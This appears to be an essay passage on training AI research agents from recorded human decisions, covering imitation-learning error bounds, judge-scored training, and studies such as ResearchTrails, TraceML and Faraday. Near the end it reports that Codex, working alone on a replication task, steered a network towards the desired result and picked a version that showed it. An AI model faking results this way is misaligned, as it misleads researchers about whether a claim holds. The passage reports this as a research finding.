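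Many paths lead to the same proposal, and a model given the proposal will write early steps that point towards it. To avoid this hindsight, Guo divides the work between two models. The Generator has only a broad question, the path so far and its tools, and can't search for anything published after a cutoff date. The Advisor has the finished proposal and checks each step. It sends a step back if, for example, the Generator searches for a paper's full title before coming across the paper, or uses a term from the final idea too early.

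These checks remove obvious leaks, but the Advisor also sends back steps that drift away from the target. If researchers could start in any of four equally promising directions, and only one led to the published idea, they would start in a wrong direction three times out of four. A Generator that has to redo its wrong turns will appear to choose the right direction first much more often, and a model trained on its path may learn that the first plausible direction usually works. The Generator may also have read the paper during training, which a cutoff on searches can't undo.

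Guo calls the sequence of stages a design convention, not a claim about how every scientist works. The trajectories can teach a model to search and document its reasoning in an orderly way. They stop before any experiment or calculation, so they include no failed calculations like the physicists' integrals.

### Five options and one outcome

Even a perfect recording of real people shows only the results of the choices they made. After eight months, the physicists might have had five options: learn the numerical technique, settle for an approximation, change variables and try the old method again, ask another group for help, or leave out the difficult integrals. They learned the technique, and by spring it worked. Changing variables might have solved the problem in two weeks, but the recording can't show how that or the other three options would have turned out.

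This is the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system one wants to improve. A model trained on the physicists' choice can learn to imitate it, but can't learn whether it was a good choice.

More records don't necessarily show which choice is better. Suppose 100 groups faced the same choice. Ninety learned the technique, and 45 of them succeeded. The other ten approximated, and eight of them succeeded. Success rates of 50% and 80% seem to favour approximating, but the ten groups may have approximated because their integrals happened to be easy to approximate, and the other 90 might have failed if they had tried it. Money and equipment also distort the record. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never uses cryo-EM, a way of imaging molecules, because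 it doesn't own the microscope. A model could learn from that laboratory's records that cryo-EM is rarely the right choice.

The essay's remedy is to reserve a small part of a grant for sometimes carrying out the second choice too. This is expensive in biology, where testing one option can take weeks of laboratory work. In computational fields, agents could try some of the rejected options for far less money. If the results were easy to check, the agents' successes would be more informative than their failures, because an agent may fail with a method that an expert could have made work.

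### What a useful record holds

A record can at least preserve the options that nobody tried. Air Street Press lists six things to write down for each decision. The table gives invented examples of all six for the decay calculation.

| What to write down | Possible entry | Would the code history show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | The method fails on one of twelve families of integrals | Partly |
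| Options considered | The five above | Only those that someone programmed |
| Expected result, confidence and cost of each | Technique: 60% chance, five months. Approximation: 95% chance, three weeks, but less precise | No |
| Choice and reason | The technique, because experiments need the precision | The choice, but the reason only if a message gives it |
| What happened | It worked after four months | Usually |
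| How it changed their view | Try the technique earlier next time | No |

They have to write the first four entries before they know the outcome, because afterwards they will tend to remember being more confident in the technique than they were. If the two physicists disagree, the record should keep both estimates, since an average would hide the disagreement.

The record of a failure should also include its cause. "The method failed" could mean that the method can't work, that the program had a bug, or that the computer ran out of memory, and a model should learn something different from each. Published negative results have often left the cause unclear. In a review of 234 negative studies from leading medical journals, only 30% discussed whether the study was large enough to detect an effect.

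According to Air Street Press, ten minutes of honest reflection per decision would be more useful than an hour of writing for show. At that rate, a project with 15 decisions, the median in ResearchTrails, would need two and a half hours of notes, or about 0.16% of a 1,600-hour calculation. A bigger problem may be that people who know their decisions will be scored start to choose what will look reasonable in the record. Where staff already work in a tool that logs everything, much of the record is created automatically, which is how Anthropic could find its 129 detours.

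### What exists for theoretical physics

None of these collections focuses on theoretical physics. Gong and colleagues say their method could extend to physics, and Minnesota NLP doesn't list it among the departments it is recruiting from. Code histories would probably work well for the parts of physics that consist of large programs, such as reducing the physicists' integrals. But they would miss derivations on paper, and a theorist who works mainly on paper may have no repository.

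Private notebooks would contain more of the reasoning, but few people write them for others to read. In *How People Manage Knowledge in their "Second Brains"* (2025), seven computer scientists at a Brazilian laboratory gave informed consent and showed interviewers their personal digital notes. Seven collections are enough to study note-taking but far too few to train a model. With physicists' notebooks, someone would also have to transcribe the handwriting and work out which pages replaced which.

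The fullest records of recent calculations in physics come from work with agents. The sessions from Schwartz's project on the C-parameter, for example, would show where a professor caught the model's mistakes. Anthropic presumably has logs of the nine-loop calculation too. As more theorists work this way, such logs will probably accumulate much faster than recordings of people working alone. They will show what experts ask for and correct, but less and less of how experts calculate without an agent.

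## What models learn from recorded research

Suppose someone had recorded the eight months that the two physicists spent on the method that failed. The simplest way to use the record would be to put it in an agent's context window while the agent works on a similar problem, which wouldn't change the model itself. The agent could read the whole record as an example, or a page of advice distilled from it, which developers call a skill. One line of the skill might be "before replacing a method, find the smallest case where it fails".

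A developer could also use imitation learning to train the model on the physicists' recorded steps. Alternatively, the developer could reward the model for proposing steps similar to those in the record. A judge compares each proposed next step with what the physicists did, and training makes the closest proposals more likely. The judge can give full credit for the same decision in different words, whereas imitation learning pushes the model towards the record's exact wording.

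Gong and colleagues tried all three uses with ResearchTrails, their collection of 599 machine-learning projects reconstructed from code histories.

### Predicting the next decision

In these tests, a model reads the first decisions of a project and predicts the next one. A second language model compares the prediction with what the researchers did. It awards up to two points for changing the same part of the project and up to two for making the same kind of change, so a perfect score is 4. The details don't have to match, so if the researchers switched to the AdamW optimiser, the prediction "replace the optimiser" would score 4.

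For the run-time test, Gong and colleagues used 19 projects to create help for the model and tested that help on 134 others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, made the predictions, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the skills. The table shows the average scores when the model was given the first one, two or three decisions.

| Help given to the model | One known | Two known | Three known |
|---|---|---|---|
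| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Two random projects | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| All 19 projects | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| The two most similar projects | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Skills from finished papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Skills from decisions in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Skills from decisions in their real order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Skills drawn from the real sequence of decisions did best throughout. On average, they added 0.29 points over both no help and skills drawn from finished papers. The gains were nearly the same when Opus 5 was the judge. Most of the benefit came from the order of the decisions, since shuffling them left the model barely better off than with no help. Skills from finished papers helped when the model knew only one decision, but hurt slightly when it knew more.

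Recorded decisions helped models more at run time than finished papers did, but the predictions were still poor. To calibrate the judge, Gong and colleagues had a model write decisions that were related to the real ones but deliberately different. These averaged 2.39, well above the 1.62 achieved with the best skills.

The comparison also favours skills based on recorded decisions. The skill that Gong and colleagues print is a guide to this particular test. For example, it includes the observation that when a project has data but no measure of success, the next decision is usually to define one. It also includes an instruction to keep details generic, which this scoring does not penalise. Finished papers contain little about the order in which researchers usually do things, so skills based on them are at a disadvantage. Knowing the usual order is useful but different from knowing which decision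 would be wise. A model would get full marks even for predicting the pointless change in the token-merging project that left every ranking the same.

Gong and colleagues also show two cases in which the skills changed the advice GPT-5.6 Sol gave a researcher. The model suggested first finding out which component was at fault, rather than proposing a remedy. The detector agent in the shadow evaluations needed this kind of advice, but two selected examples aren't enough to tell how often the skills have this effect.

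### Training on decisions

Gong and colleagues ran their training experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They asked the model for the next decision at three early points in each of 125 projects, which gave 375 examples. They first trained it to imitate the decisions of each project's researchers, then trained it further with the judge's score as the reward.

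| Stage | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Score from Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| After imitation | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| After practice with the reward | 1.51 | 1.64 |

The second judge, Opus 5, is important because GPT-5.6 Sol also gave the rewards, and a model can learn to score higher with one judge without getting better. The reward stage raised scores by almost the same amount under both judges.

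During imitation, the model assigned higher and higher probabilities to the researchers' actual decisions, but its own predictions stopped improving after three passes through the data. In the later passes, it may have been learning how the decisions were worded. In the reward stage, it wrote eight predictions for each point in a project, and training compared each one's score with the group's average. If the average was 1.5, a prediction that scored 3 became more likely and one that scored 0 became less likely. The team dropped any group in which all eight scored the same, because the model could learn nothing from it.

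Gong and colleagues didn't train a model on finished papers, so it is still unclear whether training on decisions works better. They compared decisions and papers only as sources of skills. They also measured how closely the model's suggestions matched what researchers did, not whether following those suggestions would improve a project.

### What Kaggle competitors did that agents did not

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, scores competitors' entries, so its records include a measure of success. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 4,465 human trajectories from 134 contests, with nearly 150,000 saved versions of the competitors' code. For seven of the contests, they compared 430 of these trajectories with runs by two agents, Codex and MLEvolve. Codex repeatedly edits a single program, while MLEvolve grows a tree of alternative programs. Both used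 GPT-5.4 mini and had 12 hours per contest.

People changed direction in 25% of their edits, for example by switching to a different type of model or a new way of validating results. Codex did so in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. MLEvolve gained nothing from changing direction so often. Yan and colleagues counted each of the next three edits after a change of direction as +1 if it improved the score and −1 if it lowered it. People averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve averaged −0.008.

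The best competitors also went back to approaches they had set aside, in 9% of the versions where this was possible. Of these returns, 78% ended with a higher score than the version they went back to. Codex returned to an earlier approach once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. Codex was good at recovering after its score dropped, but it recovered by adjusting its current program. Yan and colleagues suggest giving agents a searchable record of their own earlier attempts. Mishra-Sharma's agent kept a lab notebook for a similar purpose.

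A third difference was in ensembling, or combining the predictions of several models. Top competitors mostly added new models, while 78% of Codex's ensemble edits only changed the weights of existing ones. For people, adding or replacing a model raised the chance of improvement in the next version by 6.4 percentage points, while changing only the weights lowered it by 5.8. Checking only whether an agent used ensembling would have missed this difference.

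These comparisons are far from equal, because the people had weeks and could copy from one another. About a fifth of the 430 trajectories contain at least one version nearly identical to someone else's code. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model, and a stronger one might change direction more sensibly.

Yan and colleagues then condensed their findings into about 1,000 tokens of advice, which they gave to Codex at the start of each contest and every 30 minutes afterward. Codex's scores improved in five of the seven contests, and the changes in the other two were within the noise. Reminders on the same schedule without the advice brought no gain. These results are better evidence for the value of human records than the ResearchTrails scores, because they measure how well the agent did rather than how closely it resembled people. But Codex ran with the advice only once per contest, and the team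 had drawn its lessons from the same seven contests.

Codex also took some of the advice too literally. A rule drawn from human practice can easily leave out the exceptions that made it work. When Codex was told not to rely on a single held-out portion of the data for validation, it stopped using one altogether, although the best competitors still used one about a quarter of the time.

### How small errors grow in imitation

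In long projects, a model that learns by imitation is prone to compounding its errors. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a small error leads to an unfamiliar situation, where larger errors take the model further from anything the expert recorded. Suppose a model has learned from records of physicists who rarely get a sign wrong, and it gets one wrong in its second week. Its next table then contains numbers unlike any in the records, so it has no example of what to do and is more likely to make another mistake.

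A simple calculation from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows how quickly this adds up. Let a project have H steps, let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and assume that the model never gets back on track. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it ruins the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected number of ruined steps is

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to H

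which is about εH²/2 as long as εH is small. With one mistake per thousand steps, a project of 100 steps loses about 4.9 steps on average and one of 200 steps loses about 18.8. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) credits this kind of bound to Syed and Schapire (2010) and Ross and colleagues (2011).

Recording more projects reduces the loss from plain imitation. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the loss is at most proportional to SH²/N, where S is the number of possible situations, H is the length of a project, and N is the number of recorded projects. Keeping this limit the same for projects twice as long would require four times as many recorded projects.

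Ross and colleagues also proposed the standard remedy, known as DAgger. The model does the work itself, and the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached. The model then trains on these answers as well, and the process repeats, so the model sees examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If a mistake takes five steps to undo, the expected loss falls to about 5εH, which grows only in proportion to the project's length. That is half a step in a project of 100 steps and one step in a project of 200. The loss grows this slowly only if mistakes can be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions, no method can avoid H² growth in the worst case, even if the model can consult the expert as it works.

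Some existing records have the form DAgger needs. In both the mathematics student's work on Outlier and Schwartz's sessions with Claude, an expert responded to a model's mistakes. A recording of a physicist working alone contains only the physicist's mistakes. An hour of logs from supervised agents may therefore be more useful than an hour of such a recording for teaching a model to recover from its mistakes.

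### When the bound is too pessimistic

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that plain imitation can do much better than the H² bound suggests. Suppose again that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the model is capable of learning the expert's rule exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most a constant times

R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

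R is the largest total reward a project can earn, n is the number of recorded projects, and |Π| is the number of rules the model could learn. The formula does not include the project's length. A model that reproduces many whole projects will probably reproduce the next one too. If it keeps taking the same steps as the expert, it avoids the unfamiliar situations where errors grow.

The bound can still grow with project length through its other terms. If every step needs a separate rule, with A options in each of S situations, there are A^(SH) possible sets of rules, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to H. If each step also earns one point, R equals H, and the bound contains H² again. Imitating long projects is therefore most promising when the same habits apply throughout, such as testing every new formula in a known special case.

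Research fits these assumptions badly. Two good physicists can make different choices in the same situation, so a collection of their records doesn't follow one fixed rule. The dataset is also small. With 125 projects, a billion possible rules and δ = 5%, the expression is about 0.19R before the constant, which would already be a large loss, and a model with eight billion parameters can represent far more than a billion rules. The theorem shows that imitation doesn't necessarily fail on long projects, but it gives no useful guarantee for a dataset like ResearchTrails.

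Gong and colleagues' tests can't show whether errors grow this way in practice, because at each point the model continued from the real researchers' decisions rather than its own earlier predictions. Testing this would require letting the model run a whole project.

### Practice on generated tasks

Models can practice against a checker without human records, but they need many suitable tasks. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 create them. It proposed 1,000 topics, matched them with real datasets where needed, and wrote a basic solution and a scoring program for each. It then ran every task and tried to repair those that failed, which left 555 working tasks.

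GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, producing about 34,000 recorded attempts. Cai and colleagues kept about 17,000 of the better ones and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. This is still imitation learning, but the expert is another model and the scoring program selects the attempts to copy. Training only on attempts that beat the basic solution worked better than training on all of them. Cai and colleagues call reinforcement learning on the same tasks a natural next step.

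The trained models improved on two benchmarks in which agents do machine-learning work. On MLGym, average scores rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model. On MLAgentBench, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, although its scores varied a lot between runs. Before training, the models often got stuck repeating the same useless edit. Afterwards, they mostly escaped such loops and more often failed by submitting answers in the wrong format.

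Cai and colleagues also used a weaker expert, the open model Qwen3-32B, and report gains of about 3%. This result is less convincing because, for the 8-billion-parameter model, the whole gain came from one of three evaluation runs. Another run got worse, and the third barely changed.

The trajectories were also short. About 35% of the raw attempts exceeded the 32,768-token limit. Training on shortened versions of them gave worse results than leaving them out, so the models learned only from work that fit within the limit. Schwartz's project was about a thousand times that long.

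### Faraday and the figures it replicates

An automatic score is harder to define for a task such as replicating a published experiment. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this task, with a language model as the judge. Their agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs Codex, which writes the code using the much larger GPT-5.5. The training tasks come from Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 papers about machine learning and its use in science. In each task, one figure is removed from a paper, and the agent has one hour on a seventh of a GPU to reproduce it. The original experiment is often too large for that, so the agent has to decide how to shrink it while preserving what it was meant to show.

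For every task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to review the original figure, the agent's code and the full record of its work. The judge scores how closely the new figure matches the original, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent acted honestly. In training, the judge scores each attempt three times to reduce noise.

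The judge also estimates how much each turn of the agent's work contributed to the result. If an attempt has two turns of equal length and the judge rates one three times as important as the other, training gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 each. The model learns more from each attempt this way than it would from a single verdict. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that sparse rewards that are hard to verify can make this kind of training stall or collapse.

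Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks. Its average on the held-out tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues also ran 24 rounds of automatic rewriting on the instructions for GPT-5.5 on its own, but this hardly helped.

Faraday was trained to score well with the kind of judge that produced these scores, which gives it an advantage over the other models. The judge's rankings agreed only modestly with those of human experts, at 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. In a separate study, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these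 were cases in which the judge had already scored Faraday much higher, so they don't show which agent people would prefer on average.

Some of what Faraday learned looks like research judgement. In one task, it had to train a network to produce a regular rhythm. When the training failed, Codex started building the network by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing the claim. Faraday stopped Codex and found a way to make the training work. When Codex worked alone on the same task, it steered the network towards the desired result and then picked a version that showed it.

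Practising this way on whole research projects would be very expensive. Each update of Faraday used 80 attempts of up to an hour each, and judging them could take 40 hours of running time for the judge. Training lasted at least 461 updates, or almost 37,000 attempts. If each attempt cost $1,000, the low end of the cost of one route to the nine-loop amplitude, they would cost about $37 million in total. Falck and colleagues instead train on small tasks and hope that the skills carry over to longer projects. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks that allowed up to eight hours and eight GPUs, but eight tasks are too few to show whether the skills carry over.

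### Carrying out work and choosing a direction

Where results are quick to check, a model can learn to carry out the work by trying many times and keeping what passes. Records of experts doing the same work would only save it some practice. Choices of research direction can't be checked as quickly, so expert records should be most useful for teaching a model to make them.

The first half of the argument has reasonable support. Cai and colleagues' models learned to run and improve experiments without seeing anyone do it, and so did Faraday. The Kaggle results fit it less well. Although those contests have exact scores, advice based on human practice still helped Codex, partly with routine matters such as how to combine models. A small model with 12 hours may not have enough time to discover what people already know.

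Faraday, however, learned to make some choices about direction without any record of human choices. How long it takes to find out whether a choice was good may matter more than whether it concerns execution or direction. In a one-hour task, a model can make eight attempts and compare them. In the decay calculation, the physicists needed several months to find out whether the numerical technique would work. A model can't practise that choice thousands of times, so records of what people did may be the only practical source of examples, even though each record shows the outcome of only one option.

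In physics, a program that checks only the answer can also reward a model that reached it without physical insight. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, give the example of finding the average position of a particle in a symmetric valley, in a state of definite energy. A model could work out the full wave function and calculate a long integral. A good physicist would notice that left and right are equivalent, so the average must be the centre. Both methods give the same answer and would earn the same reward. Lu and colleagues want training data made for physics and rewards that reflect the quality of the reasoning. They reported in March 2026 that models trying to replicate research carry out standard procedures correctly but fail at the step that requires a new insight. The nine-loop calculation, which came later, needed few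 such steps.

Some physics problems would be very well suited to practice against a checker. Lu and colleagues point to problems with an enormous number of candidates and a quick test for each, such as finding codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Records of human research would probably help models less with these problems than with ones where a physicist has to decide which approximation to trust.

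None of these studies tests the argument directly. A direct test would give four copies of the same model equal computing budgets and train one on finished papers, one on recorded decisions, one by practice against a checker, and one on both recorded decisions and practice. Each would then carry out new projects from start to finish, and experts who didn't know which model did the work would judge the results. The test would need many projects. With three attempts at each of the 56 projects in FrontierPhysics, it could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 27% to about 41%, but it could easily miss a smaller improvement.

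For physics, someone would first have to collect the records. An easier start would be to take logs like those from Schwartz's project, write one set of skills from the logs and another from the finished paper, and give each set to an agent with a similar calculation. Gong and colleagues have already made this comparison for predicting decisions. In physics, researchers would check whether the calculation comes out right and count how often a physicist has to step in.
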